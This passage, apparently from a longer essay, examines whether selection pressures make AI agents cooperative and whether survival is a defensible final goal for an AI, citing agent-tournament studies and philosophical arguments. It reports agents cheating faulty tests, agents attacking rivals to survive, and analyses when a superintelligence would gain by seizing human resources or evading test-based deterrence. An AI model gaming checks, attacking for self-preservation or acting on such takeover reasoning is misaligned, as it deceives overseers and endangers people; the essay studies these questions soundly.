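Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It punishes less severely than Grim Trigger, so it sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. Around 1980 it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, against much more elaborate programs, and many people concluded that being nice is advantageous. But a long future only makes cooperation possible and doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in a stable position, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

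Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments that included language models. Most began with 24 players, two for each of ten classic strategies and two for each of two models. The main versions used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well got more places in the next phase.

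With a 90% chance of another round, Gemini kept its two places and OpenAI's model rose from two to three. With a 25% chance, below the threshold, Gemini cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves and rose from two places to 16. OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had died out by the third phase, as had Tit for Tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that are now old, but the results roughly match the formula's prediction.

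*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tests aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies that four newer models wrote for the same game. Twelve players using these strategies competed until one of the three types had taken over. When the types started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and aggression never won more than 27% of runs.

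Cooperation did worse when eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Aggression won up to 77% of runs, only 10 percentage points above the 67% expected by chance for a group that starts with eight of the twelve places. But selection did little to help cooperation, even though matches lasted 1,000 rounds, long enough for players to reward and punish one another.

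Cooperation also depends on which agents interact. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, the instructions of 50 agents evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on the network that connected the agents. Strategic skill does not automatically bring cooperation either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that they behaved much alike when competing or coordinating but differed 48-fold in cooperation.

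### Group selection

Selection can also act on groups. A defector may do better than its companions, while a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors. In a simple model that *From Genes to Weights* (2026) summarises, competition between groups favours cooperation if

b / c > 1 + n / m

where n is the size of each group and m is the number of groups. With 100 groups of 10, an act of help has to bring a little more than 1.1 times its cost. With 10 groups of 1,000, it has to bring more than 101 times its cost.

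Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played three games about shared benefits, including one about whether to contribute to a public good. Language models wrote the assistants' strategies under instructions such as "selfish" or "altruistic". Users tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more.

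After 2,000 generations in groups of four, welfare was between 57% and 91% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, selfish instructions dominated and welfare was between 4% and 23%. The 512 users form 128 groups of four but only eight groups of 64, so by the formula cooperation would need a benefit of about 1.03 times its cost in groups of four and 9 times its cost in groups of 64. The formula assumes lasting groups, whereas Willis and colleagues kept reshuffling theirs, but it correctly predicts that cooperation does better in smaller groups.

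Cooperation fares even worse when there is only one group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute to a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everybody risked losing what they had kept. All six faced the same risk, so whoever contributed least could expect to finish ahead of the others. Huynh and colleagues measured what five commercial models earned against one another, then calculated which would spread if agents copied high earners.

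In a population of six agents, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of loss, groups of the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. Once the population reached seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and others in which agents' prompts turned to defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

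Cooperators also need a way to exclude cheats. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), deceptive agents died out in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a partner could stop cooperating with them, but prospered in a public goods game, where nobody could deny them a share.

Good rules can make selection reward cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. When they added repeated play, reputations, mediators who could act for the players, or binding contracts, selection for higher earnings increased cooperation. Contracts and mediators worked best, while cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners varied.

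This is probably the best evidence for the hopeful view, but somebody has to enforce the contracts, and a superintelligence might be stronger than any enforcer. Contracts also have gaps, and *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that incentives alone always lose some welfare when contracts can't distinguish all the relevant things that might happen. The paper proposes using agents that also give weight to other people's welfare, which is a different final goal from fitness.

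The cooperation that group selection rewards may be limited to the group, as with Darwin's self-sacrificing tribes. Earlier experiments found that AI agents sorted into arbitrarily named groups favoured their own, though *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) questions the simplest reading of those results. AIs that cooperated well with one another but not with us could be more dangerous than AIs that quarrelled among themselves. A singleton would have no rival groups to push it towards cooperation.

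### Agents that can starve

Other experiments put AI agents in simulated worlds where they can die. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where every move used energy. Agents could gather more, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers did not tell them to survive. When energy was plentiful, the agents reproduced and shared.

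In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to gather more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%, and GPT-4.1 did neither. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few trials. GPT-4o's tendency to attack also doesn't look much like an instinct, since one sentence largely removed it.

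Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless see a basis for what they call ecological alignment. Agents that share society's values would get resources and support, so the pressure to survive would make cooperation worthwhile. This is plausible for agents that depend on people for electricity and income, but an agent that could get both on its own would lose that reason to cooperate.

The kind of competition also affects how agents treat one another. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents could die, even under moderate pressure. When all agents survived and competed only to reproduce, there were no attacks. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stopped operating once they used up their allowance of text, and they sometimes gave one another self-serving advice when competing.

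These experiments mostly test how existing models react to danger, which depends on their training. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of selection. Twenty agents, all running the same model with different written instructions, answered arithmetic questions for money. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt.

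One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. The other paid for any answer, right or wrong, but charged for every piece of text an agent generated. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. In a control group, where Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise could have been chance.

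The agents didn't know how either market paid, so they could not have been scheming. The second market simply kept agents that were cheap to run and nearly useless to anyone who needed a correct answer. An AI population under selection can serve its customers well, but only if an agent's survival depends on doing so.

### Cheating by example

AI agents can also become less cooperative without any selection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. Of the agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty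 test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating spread here by imitation rather than selection, since the models never changed and cheats left no more copies than honest agents did. Unlike the users whom Willis and colleagues simulated, the agents didn't reliably copy success. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Imitation can work quickly, but people may also be able to slow it quickly. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%.

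### When one side is much stronger

The agents in these experiments were roughly equal in power, but a superintelligence and humanity would not be. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Joshua Fox argued that kindness for the sake of gain depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward. His example was people's treatment of horses. People fed and stabled enormous numbers of horses while they needed them for ploughing and transport, and kept far fewer once they had engines.

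The prisoner's dilemma shows why retaliation matters. If the weaker player cannot stop cooperating, the stronger player can take 5 in every round, for an expected total of 5 / (1 − δ). This is more than the 3 / (1 − δ) from cooperating, whatever the probability δ of another round. A higher δ increases the total from exploitation as well as the total from cooperation.

People might at least be able to stop trading with an AI that mistreats them. Suppose this trade is worth 1 unit a round to the AI, and there is always a 0.99 chance that it will continue for another round. Its expected value is

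1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

If the AI could seize resources worth more than 100 and never trade with people again, it would gain by doing so. A more patient AI would not necessarily prefer to trade, because land and power stations also stay useful. If the seized resources yielded 2 units a round for as long as the trade would have lasted, they would be worth twice as much as the trade, whatever its length. If the AI learned to do nine-tenths of what people had done for it, the trade would be worth only 10.

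According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both do better by trading than by not trading, even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does comparatively well. The principle doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would do better by trading with people than by taking their land.

A better reply is that conflict causes losses even for the winner. If seizing resources worth 120 would destroy a quarter of their value, the AI would be left with 90 and should prefer to trade if trading would bring it more than that. People can increase the AI's losses by defending themselves and keeping control of things it needs. But as the AI becomes more capable, it may be able to win with smaller losses.

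The AI might also suspect that its opportunity is a test. Say it believes that there is a chance t that the resources are fake and that its developers will shut it down if it tries to take them. Seizing resources worth S then pays only if

(1 − t)S > 100

A test probability of one in six removes the advantage if S is 120, but the probability would have to be 99% if S is 10,000. Uncertainty about tests is therefore a useful deterrent against small thefts but a weak one against taking over the world. An AI could also wait for evidence that no tester could plausibly fake before acting.

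The most ambitious reply is about reputation. However powerful an AI is, it can't be certain that it will never meet something stronger, such as an older superintelligence from another star, which might judge it by how it treated people. Let q be the chance that such an agent finds out and punishes it, and L what it would lose. Punishment outweighs a gain of G from mistreating people if

qL > G

If the AI's future is worth a billion units, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it outweighs any gain below 1,000.

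Arguments from tiny chances of enormous losses can support almost any conclusion, though. The stronger agent might not care how the AI had treated people, just as most people don't choose business partners by how they treat animals. It might prefer a ruthless ally, or punish the AI for wasting resources on us. The AI could also earn a reputation for dealing fairly with equals while exploiting everyone weaker. If Carlsmith is right that there may be no aliens within reach, the AI may never meet a stronger agent.

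Cannon is more hopeful than Fox. He points to the growing influence of the animal rights movement, and doubts that a superintelligence could last if it were too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that have made humans more benevolent. But he agrees that engineers should carefully build benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge.

The animal rights movement is an encouraging example because it shows that people can care about creatures that will never repay them. But people who campaign for better conditions for hens do so because they think the hens' suffering matters, and rarely to increase their own fitness. An AI that felt the same about humans would have a reason to treat us well after we stopped being useful, whereas an AI that valued only its own fitness would not.

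## Whether survival is less arbitrary than other goals

Someone could admit that selection is often cruel and rewards cooperation only under certain conditions, and still want an AI to value survival. Designers have to give the AI some goal, and if every candidate is arbitrary, a harsh goal that comes from nature may seem better than a kind one that somebody made up.

A choice can be arbitrary because nobody had a reason for it, like a number drawn from a hat, or because the reasons for it would persuade only certain kinds of mind. People have reasons for valuing music, for example, but those reasons might mean nothing to an alien that cannot hear. Most advocates of survival object that human values are arbitrary in this second sense, and they hope that survival is less so.

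They give four main reasons for this hope. In each, they combine a fact with a premise about value, which they often leave unstated, and conclude that an AI should have survival as its final goal.

| Fact | Premise about value |
|---|---|
| Nearly every agent has reason to want to survive. | Whatever nearly every agent has reason to want is worth having for its own sake. |
| Values disappear when everyone who holds them dies out. | A value that is going to disappear is mistaken. |
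| Whether something survives doesn't depend on human taste. | A goal is better justified if people can define it without mentioning human taste. |
| Every living thing already aims to perpetuate itself. | An AI should aim at whatever living things aim at. |

The factual premises are roughly true, except the one about living things, which is disputable. But more evidence for them would not establish the premises about value. Turchin accepted this, although he thought highly of survival. On the Principia Cybernetica Web, he describes goals as a hierarchy in which people settle conflicts between goals by appealing to a higher one. He says knowledge can make a decision "almost inevitable" but never logically necessary. A driver who learns that the bridge ahead has collapsed will almost inevitably brake, but only because she wants to live.

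### The appeal of universal goals

Yudkowsky's *Invisible Frameworks* is mainly about the premise that whatever nearly every agent wants is worth having. Apart from the difficulty of deciding which goals nearly every agent has, he asks why anybody would find this premise appealing.

Survival is not the only goal that can be measured, although Mijic thought that choosing it replaced taste with measurement. People can also count how many residents of a town are healthy, or something as arbitrary as the number of teapots in Belgium. Yudkowsky points out that health, knowledge and happiness can all be objective in this sense if people define them precisely.

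Mijic needed universality to be objective in a stronger sense, as a reason that any mind would recognise. But a paperclip maximiser could learn that most agents find travel useful and still see no reason to change its goal. Yudkowsky suggests that universality impresses humans because we evolved an instinct that a valid argument should persuade anybody. If so, people who choose survival to avoid relying on human instincts are still relying on one.

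Yudkowsky calls a standard for judging goals a framework, and says it is invisible when people look only at the answers it gives. Mijic asked whether each candidate goal was universal, but not why universality mattered. Yudkowsky makes the same criticism of people who find it obvious that the correct morality is the one that helps you survive.

### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a framework its readers don't share, which makes the framework easier to notice. The Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They agree that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct, but can't explain why. An early leader built a heap of 91 and his followers copied it, until later generations realised with some regret that 91 was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher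 placed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103.

The Pebblesorters unknowingly follow the rule that a correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime. They are about to build a superintelligence, and few of them are worried, because they assume that anything so clever would immediately see that a heap of 8 is wrong.

One reader of the parable observed that a superintelligence would recognise the Pebblesorters' rule. Another replied that human readers recognise it too, and asked whether they would now devote their lives to sorting pebbles. Understanding what the Pebblesorters want doesn't make anybody else want it. Similarly, an AI could know exactly which things survive natural selection and care no more about being one of them than we care whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime.

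### Mijic's concession

Mijic at first thought that Yudkowsky was setting an impossible standard. On his reading, Yudkowsky's argument was that a moral theory is objectively right only if every possible computer program would agree with it. No theory can meet this standard, because somebody can always write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. Mijic's complaint is fair, since the same program would disagree with arithmetic, and few people conclude that arithmetic is subjective. He thought that other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", could still show that some systems of value were special.

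After long thought, he decided that Yudkowsky was largely correct. He wrote that finding universality compelling is "itself an axiological preference", meaning a preference about what has value, and that people can in principle reject any such preference. He thought he could probably still rescue the idea of an "objectively canonical" set of values, but added, "who cares?" Similarly, even if survival has a special place among possible goals, an agent might have no reason to care about that.

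One of Mijic's critics thought that Yudkowsky (2001) had settled the matter years earlier with a single sentence in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Yudkowsky wrote that the fact that many goal systems share a subgoal (an instrumental goal) "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system". The surrounding discussion makes clear that this applies to survival. A mind whose final goal is to end its own existence would not try to survive. A mind would also have no reason to go on existing once it had achieved its only goal, if nothing could undo the achievement.

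In Yudkowsky's account, even an ordinary agent doesn't strictly need to survive. It needs the future to contain some capable agent with the same goals, even one that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran. So nearly all agents want somebody to keep working on their goals. This is a much weaker basis for survival as a universal value, because each agent wants this for its own goals, just as it wants energy for them.

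### Values that disappear

The argument from disappearance holds that values that don't help their holders last will vanish, so an AI might as well start with a value that won't. This argument doesn't depend on agreement about values. Its forecast may be wrong, for instance if a singleton prevents competition or if caring about other things barely reduces an AI's chance of lasting.

In *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality*, a discussion of an essay Yudkowsky published on 14 August 2008, one commenter notes that societies last longer if their idea of right and wrong helps them last, which explains why nobody meets societies of Pebblesorters. The commenter then asks whether lasting and gaining influence *should* be the measure of a morality, but leaves open which standard that "should" refers to. Survivors could pass when judged by their own standard, but any other group could also pass when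 judged by its own.

The disappearance of a value doesn't show that it was mistaken. The Shakers, a Christian community that required celibacy, have almost died out. They also believed in pacifism and in equality between men and women. Their decline is good evidence that celibacy is a poor way to maintain a community, but hardly evidence against pacifism or equality. Nor does the survival of a practice show that it was right, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

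The argument also depends on choosing a time at which to judge which values have survived, because if the universe eventually becomes unable to support any kind of mind, every value will disappear, including the value of survival. An advocate could reply that values are better the longer they last. But that would make a dull value that lasted a billion years better than a wonderful one that lasted half as long, and only someone who already cared about duration above all else would have reason to agree.

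People who care about something usually want it to continue after they die, so they have good reason to found schools, write constitutions and avoid wars they would lose. Survival is then only a means to what they care about, as it would be for Pebblesorters who wanted somebody to go on making correct heaps.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggests that human morality is different because it reinforces itself. People who cooperate and live well become better able to do so, whereas a heap of 13 pebbles doesn't help anyone build the next one. The commenter later decided that Yudkowsky hadn't meant this. The difference is real, and it may help explain why something like human morality would be more common in the universe than pebble-sorting. But a protection racket can also reinforce itself, by using what it extorts from one street to hire thugs for the next.

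### The claim that there is only one goal

An advocate could avoid the question of which goal is best by arguing that only one is possible. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, claims that researchers who treat an AI's survival as a means to other goals have the relationship backwards. The argument is roughly this:

1. Anything that fails to keep itself going disappears before it can achieve much else.
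2. Other apparent goals therefore exist only because pursuing them helps things keep going.
3. If anything deserves to be called a final goal, it is self-perpetuation, and this will be as true of AI as of animals.

Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid hunts on moonlit nights, when a predator below could see it as a dark shape against the surface. Bacteria in its light organ hide it by glowing about as brightly as the sky, and the squid feeds them sugar in return. In open water, where glowing would be dangerous, the bacteria stay dark. They detect the difference by releasing a signalling chemical that builds up only when many of them are crowded together. Above a certain concentration, the chemical switches on the genes for making light. Freestone thinks it would be backwards to call the bacteria's survival a by-product of their glowing.

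That is surely right about the bacteria. Freestone doesn't recommend survival as a goal for AI, expects an AI more powerful than humanity to kill us, and urges people not to build one. Freestone also doubts that anything has goals in the strict sense. But if the argument worked, it would help advocates of survival, because designers could hardly call survival an arbitrary goal if no other goal were possible.

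The argument depends on Freestone's claim that something can perpetuate itself without pursuing any other goal, but can't pursue another goal without perpetuating itself. Similarly, you can buy a cinema ticket without watching the film, but you normally can't watch the film without a ticket. This doesn't make the ticket the purpose of the evening. Survival may likewise be only a very general means, even if every other goal depends on it.

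An agent also needs to survive only as long as its goal requires. Freestone accepts that systems can pursue things that destroy them. Predators sometimes eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, and a parasite can be so deadly that it dies out along with its hosts. An AI might wipe out humanity and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. These examples show that self-destructive behaviour eventually ends, but until then the system is doing something other than perpetuating itself.

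A commenter gives the example of sex, which many people want without wanting children. Similarly, an AI whose developers upgraded it whenever it pleased them might come to want to please them rather than to get upgrades. Freestone replies that if enough people separated sex from reproduction, humanity would start to disappear. That is true, but it implies that those people would have a different goal in the meantime. Freestone also says that an animal's genes, rather than its body, perpetuate themselves in the long run. If so, the survival of the genes, rather than of the animal, explains the animal's behaviour, which is a poor basis for saying that every agent really aims at its own survival.

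### Rand's indestructible robot

The most ambitious argument for survival is that nothing could matter to an agent that wasn't trying to stay alive. The Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand made this argument the foundation of her philosophy, Objectivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* notes that most professional philosophers reject her work, but her argument is useful here because she tries to derive every value from the difference between life and death. Rand (1964), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, reasons as follows:

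1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
2. Only something that faces an alternative can have goals or values.
3. The fundamental alternative is between existence and non-existence, and only living things face it.
4. Only living things can therefore have values.
5. Every chain of means has to end in something valued for its own sake, and for a living thing this is its own life.
6. Whatever furthers an organism's life is therefore good for it, and whatever threatens its life is bad.

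She believes this bridges the gap between "is" and "ought", because what a living thing is determines what it ought to do.

Rand supports the link between life and value by imagining an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage, destroy or change. She says it would have nothing to gain or lose and so couldn't have interests or goals.

The example is persuasive partly because nothing affects this robot, so it couldn't even notice its surroundings. A robot that could see and learn but couldn't be destroyed might want to keep a beach free of litter. It would then face an alternative between a clean beach and a dirty one, even though its existence was never at risk. Similarly, the gods of Greek myth can't die, but they care a great deal about who wins the Trojan War.

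In 1971 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Rand had assumed, without proof, that a non-living thing can't be harmed. Real robots can break, and if having something to lose is enough for having values, an AI that its owners can delete might have values without being alive. But Rand's argument is still hard to use for choosing an AI's goal. A superintelligence that protected itself with enough defences and backup copies would become more like her indestructible robot and, by her reasoning, would have nothing left to value once it was perfectly safe.

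Other steps are doubtful too. In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, Huemer objects that the argument begs the question from the start by assuming that things are valuable only to particular agents. Someone who thinks a forest is worth preserving even if nobody benefits from it would reject that assumption.

The claim that chains of means must end somewhere is much older than Rand. Moen, in *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, quotes Aristotle's version, that desire would be empty if we chose everything for the sake of something else. This is plausible, but the chain needn't end in survival. Philosophers have proposed many other final goals, and one person may have several. Somebody might work for money, and want the money partly for concerts and partly for a sister's medical treatment.

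Rand supports her choice of final goal by claiming that plants and animals automatically act to preserve their own lives and can't act for their own destruction. Pacific salmon are a clear counterexample, because they make a single breeding run that kills them.

### Nozick's objection about cancer

Nozick also argued that even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is a value. That conclusion requires another premise, and an obvious one is that having values is itself valuable. Life would then be valuable because nobody can have values without it.

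The blog post *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015) describes Nozick's counterexample. People value a cure for cancer, but they wouldn't if nobody ever got cancer. If having values is valuable, and cancer is necessary for having this value, then cancer is valuable too.

A defender of Rand could repair the premise by saying that having *some* values is valuable, not that each one is worth having. Cancer is necessary for only one value, whereas life is supposedly necessary for all of them. This avoids the absurd result but leaves the premise with little support. Somebody who cares about a daughter, a garden and a football club doesn't usually also care about having things to care about. And if life matters because it allows people to have values, it is a means, whereas Rand wanted to show that it is an end.

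Some of Rand's defenders reply that she doesn't need the extra premise, because "value" means what is good for an organism's life. This turns her conclusion into a definition, which people can question in the way that Moore questioned other definitions of goodness. For example, a nun may value staying alive only because it lets her serve God, and she still seems to understand the word "value".

It is also not entirely clear what Rand means by life. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that challenges the robot argument quotes her line "Achieving life is not the equivalent of avoiding death". She admired people who think, work and create, not those who merely keep breathing. If life means mere survival, it gives her the sharp alternative her argument needs, since everyone is either alive or dead, but it hardly tells anyone how to live. A life of thinking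 and creating offers more guidance, but people can think and create to a greater or lesser degree, so this idea of life doesn't follow from the alternative between existence and non-existence. A designer who took the argument as a reason to make an AI value its survival would get only the idea of life as mere survival.

### Constitutivism and shmagents

A more careful way to link agency with survival comes from constitutivism, the view that some aims are part of what it is to be an agent, so anything that acts already has them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that agents aim to hold themselves together as unified selves, and David Velleman argues that they aim to make sense of what they do. Neither claims that agents must value survival above all, but an advocate could adapt the approach:

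1. Part of being an agent is aiming to remain one.
2. Anyone who asks "Why should I care about surviving?" is looking for a reason to act, and is therefore an agent.
3. Anyone who asks the question therefore already aims to survive.

This argument's premise that agents aim to remain agents is probably false. A firefighter who enters a burning building to save a child, knowing that she won't get out, is acting for a reason. She has to exist in order to act, but existing is not the aim of her action. The argument would be attractive if it worked, because nobody could coherently reject its conclusion.

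David Enoch made an objection in 2006 that applies even if agents by definition aim to survive. He imagines a "shmagent", which is just like an agent except that it lacks the aim that agents supposedly must have. A person can then ask what is so good about being an agent rather than a shmagent. Similarly, if playing chess involves trying to checkmate your opponent, somebody who moves the pieces to make a pretty pattern isn't playing chess, but this doesn't give them a reason to start.

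Constitutivists reply that people can leave a chess game but can't step outside agency, since even wondering whether to be an agent is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to stop playing a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may not care whether he wins.

This reply has some force when people are deciding how to live, because they may have no alternative to being agents. It has much less force for someone designing an AI, who can choose between a system that aims to survive and one that doesn't. Even if the second system is only a shmagent, the designer can still choose to build it if it is good at curing diseases.

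### Whether human values are any better

Yudkowsky's criticism of survival applies just as much to human values. If survival is arbitrary because some minds wouldn't care about it, then so are kindness and fairness. "This would make people happy" wouldn't give a paperclip maximiser a reason to act, and the Pebblesorters would find a galaxy full of music and jokes pointless.

Yudkowsky accepts that other minds needn't share human values, but denies that this makes human values arbitrary. In his example, five people find a pie in the woods. Four want to share it equally, but the fifth, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have it all. He argues that an equal division can be fair even if Dennis is never persuaded, because fairness has a meaning of its own. If "fair" meant only "whatever everybody accepts as fair", nobody could say what they were being asked to accept.

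Yudkowsky thinks "right" similarly refers to a large collection of things, such as people being alive, happy and free to control their own lives. On this view, the Pebblesorters don't disagree with us about what is right, because they are asking which heaps are prime, or what he calls "p-right". Natural selection doesn't disagree with us either, since it has no view about what is good and only favours genes that spread. He therefore says that he chooses the human perspective "not because it is the human one, but because it is right".

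One reader defended him by saying he is no more a relativist about morality than about prime numbers. Pebblesorters don't care about morality, and humans mostly don't care about sorting pebbles into prime heaps, but both subjects still have correct answers.

Other readers thought he was hiding relativism behind a definition. One compared his definition to defining "time" as time on Earth. An astronaut on a very fast ship might measure one year between two events that people on Earth measured as five years apart. By that definition, the astronaut's answer would be wrong, but the measurement would still depend on who was making it. Others doubted that humans agree enough for "right" to refer to the same thing when different people use it.

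Yudkowsky's defence works well against the charge that human values are arbitrary like a randomly chosen number. People can give reasons for stopping torture, and these are still reasons even if a Pebblesorter would ignore them. The defence doesn't show that every mind would accept those reasons, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. His account also leaves unsolved the hard problem of working out what people's values imply when they disagree.

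### What an advocate of survival can reply

An advocate of survival could use the same defence. They could call whatever promotes survival "s-right", then say that a concern for laughter is s-arbitrary, that nobody needs to convince comedians of this, and that survival is s-right whether or not humans like it. Yudkowsky could agree with all of these claims, so his objection doesn't refute somebody who simply cares about survival more than anything else. Survival also remains no more arbitrary than human values in the sense that worries its advocates.

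But people turned to survival because they wanted a goal that didn't depend on anyone's point of view, and the copied defence makes it depend on the advocate's. The advocate is also a human being who presumably loves some people and dislikes pain, and who may not, on reflection, be willing to sacrifice everything else for survival.

Suppose physicists discovered that the laws of nature tend to produce as much pain as possible. Most people, including most advocates of survival, would surely try to resist this tendency. If so, they don't accept goals just because the universe favours them, and they like survival at least partly for what it is. Similarly, a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality* would rather not know what an objective morality required than risk finding that it differed greatly from the human one.

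Mijic offered a better reply before he changed his mind. He noted that a Pebblesorter could repeat Yudkowsky's defence of human values with only the names of the values changed. He argued that his own proposal lacked this symmetry because it picked out the unique set of things an agent has to do before it can achieve anything else. Survival does help with more goals than laughter or pebbles do, though not with every goal, since an agent could want to be destroyed. But a special role isn't by itself a reason to maximise something. The number 1 is the only positive whole number that divides every other, which makes it important in arithmetic but doesn't give anyone a reason to write down as many 1s as possible.

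An advocate could also recommend survival as a compromise, since people disagree about what is worth having but almost all of them need to stay alive to pursue it. This is a good reason to make an AI protect people's lives while they continue to argue about everything else, but not to make survival its only final goal. The compromise appeals to people because survival lets them pursue their other goals, and an AI that cared only about survival might stop them from pursuing any goal that involved risk.

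## What a survival goal would specify and what an AI would do with it

Someone who cares about survival more than anything else still has to tell a designer what to build. An AI has to choose between plans, and the goal "survive" doesn't rank them until somebody decides what should survive, where, for how long, and how much it may change. Biologists and philosophers have worked for decades on exact definitions of fitness, so a designer might hope to use one of them.

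### Biology's rival definitions

The simplest definition of fitness counts the offspring an organism actually leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, this definition implies that the other twin was fitter all along. It also makes it trivially true that the fittest leave the most offspring. Many philosophers therefore prefer the propensity interpretation, which defines fitness as a tendency to reproduce that an organism can have even if it never gets the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares this to the fragility of a glass that never breaks.

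It is hard to say how to measure this tendency. One measure is the expected number of offspring, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. But suppose one organism always leaves one offspring, while another has an equal chance of leaving none or two. Both have an expected number of one, yet the second organism's line is almost certain to die out eventually. The philosopher Robert Brandon handled such cases by subtracting a correction for how much offspring numbers vary. The form of the correction depends on the organism and its environment, so Brandon's formula alone would leave an AI's goal partly unspecified.

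Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, fill the blank by looking at growth over an unlimited number of generations. Their definition amounts to

F = exp( lim (1/t) × E[ln φ(t)] ) as t → ∞

where φ(t) is the number of descendants after t generations and E is the average over all the ways history might go. This handles the two organisms correctly. But F is zero if every possible line of descent eventually dies out. If the universe will one day be unable to support any kind of life or machine, every plan scores zero, and an AI that maximised F would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

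### Two types in a changing environment

The choice of definition can reverse a ranking even in a very simple case. Type A multiplies by 1.4 every year. Type B multiplies by 2.0 and 0.9 in alternate years, starting with 2.0. B has the higher arithmetic mean:

(2.0 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.45

But growth compounds, so the long-run result depends on the geometric mean, which is the steady multiplier that would produce the same total growth. For B this is

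√(2.0 × 0.9) ≈ 1.34

which is lower than A's 1.4. If the two types start in equal numbers, A's lead after 100 years is

1.4¹⁰⁰ / (2.0⁵⁰ × 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 70

B is ahead after one, three, five, seven and nine years, and A is ahead from the tenth year on.

The definitions diverge further if each year is good or bad for B at random, with equal odds.

| Measure of fitness | Type A | Type B | Fitter type |
|---|---|---|---|
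| Chance of growing more in one year | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Expected descendants of each founder after 100 years | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | B |
| Chance of having more descendants after 100 years | 86% | 14% | A |
| Long-run yearly multiplier | 1.40 | 1.34 | A |

B's expected number is 33 times A's because a few lucky runs of good years would produce enormous numbers of descendants. An AI that maximised expected descendants would choose B's strategy, although it would probably end up with fewer descendants than with A's.

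A higher geometric mean, which a designer might decide is what "survival" calls for, doesn't always bring a better chance of surviving. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) found this in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*. In one of their simulations, populations of 100 were all shrinking. Generalists lost about a fifth of their population every generation, while specialists lost 40% in bad years and on average nothing in good ones. The generalists had the higher geometric mean and survived more often for about the first 30 generations. After about 40, more of the specialist populations were left, presumably because some had had an unusually long run of good years. The differences were tiny, and every such population eventually dies out, but which strategy was better depended on how many generations had passed.

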